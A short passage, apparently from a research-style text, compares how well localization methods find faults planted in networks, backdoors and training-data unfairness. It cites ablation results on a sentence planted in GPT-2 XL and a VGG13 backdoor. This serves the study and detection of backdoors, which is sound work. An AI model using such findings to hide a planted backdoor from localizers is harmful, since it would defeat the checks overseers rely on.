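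A planted fault is also certain to have a location, because the experimenter chose one. Training can spread a fault across many neurons, and wider spread makes it harder to find. When Chang and colleagues planted a sentence in 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, ablation found 14.3% of those neurons. When they planted it in 1%, ablation found 4.1%, although it was allowed to select ten times as many.

Finally, the rest of the network has not adapted to damage added after training. When a fault develops during training, other components can develop that duplicate or offset it. No other component duplicated or offset the noise in layer 30, so correcting a single matrix was enough.

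Backdoors lie between these extremes. An attacker plants them, but does so through training, and they add one narrow rule to a network that otherwise works normally. This may be why localizers do so well on them. Unfairness usually comes from patterns throughout the training data, and many neurons may contribute to it. That would explain why changing random neurons removed over a third of the unfairness in the income classifier but almost none of the backdoor in VGG13.
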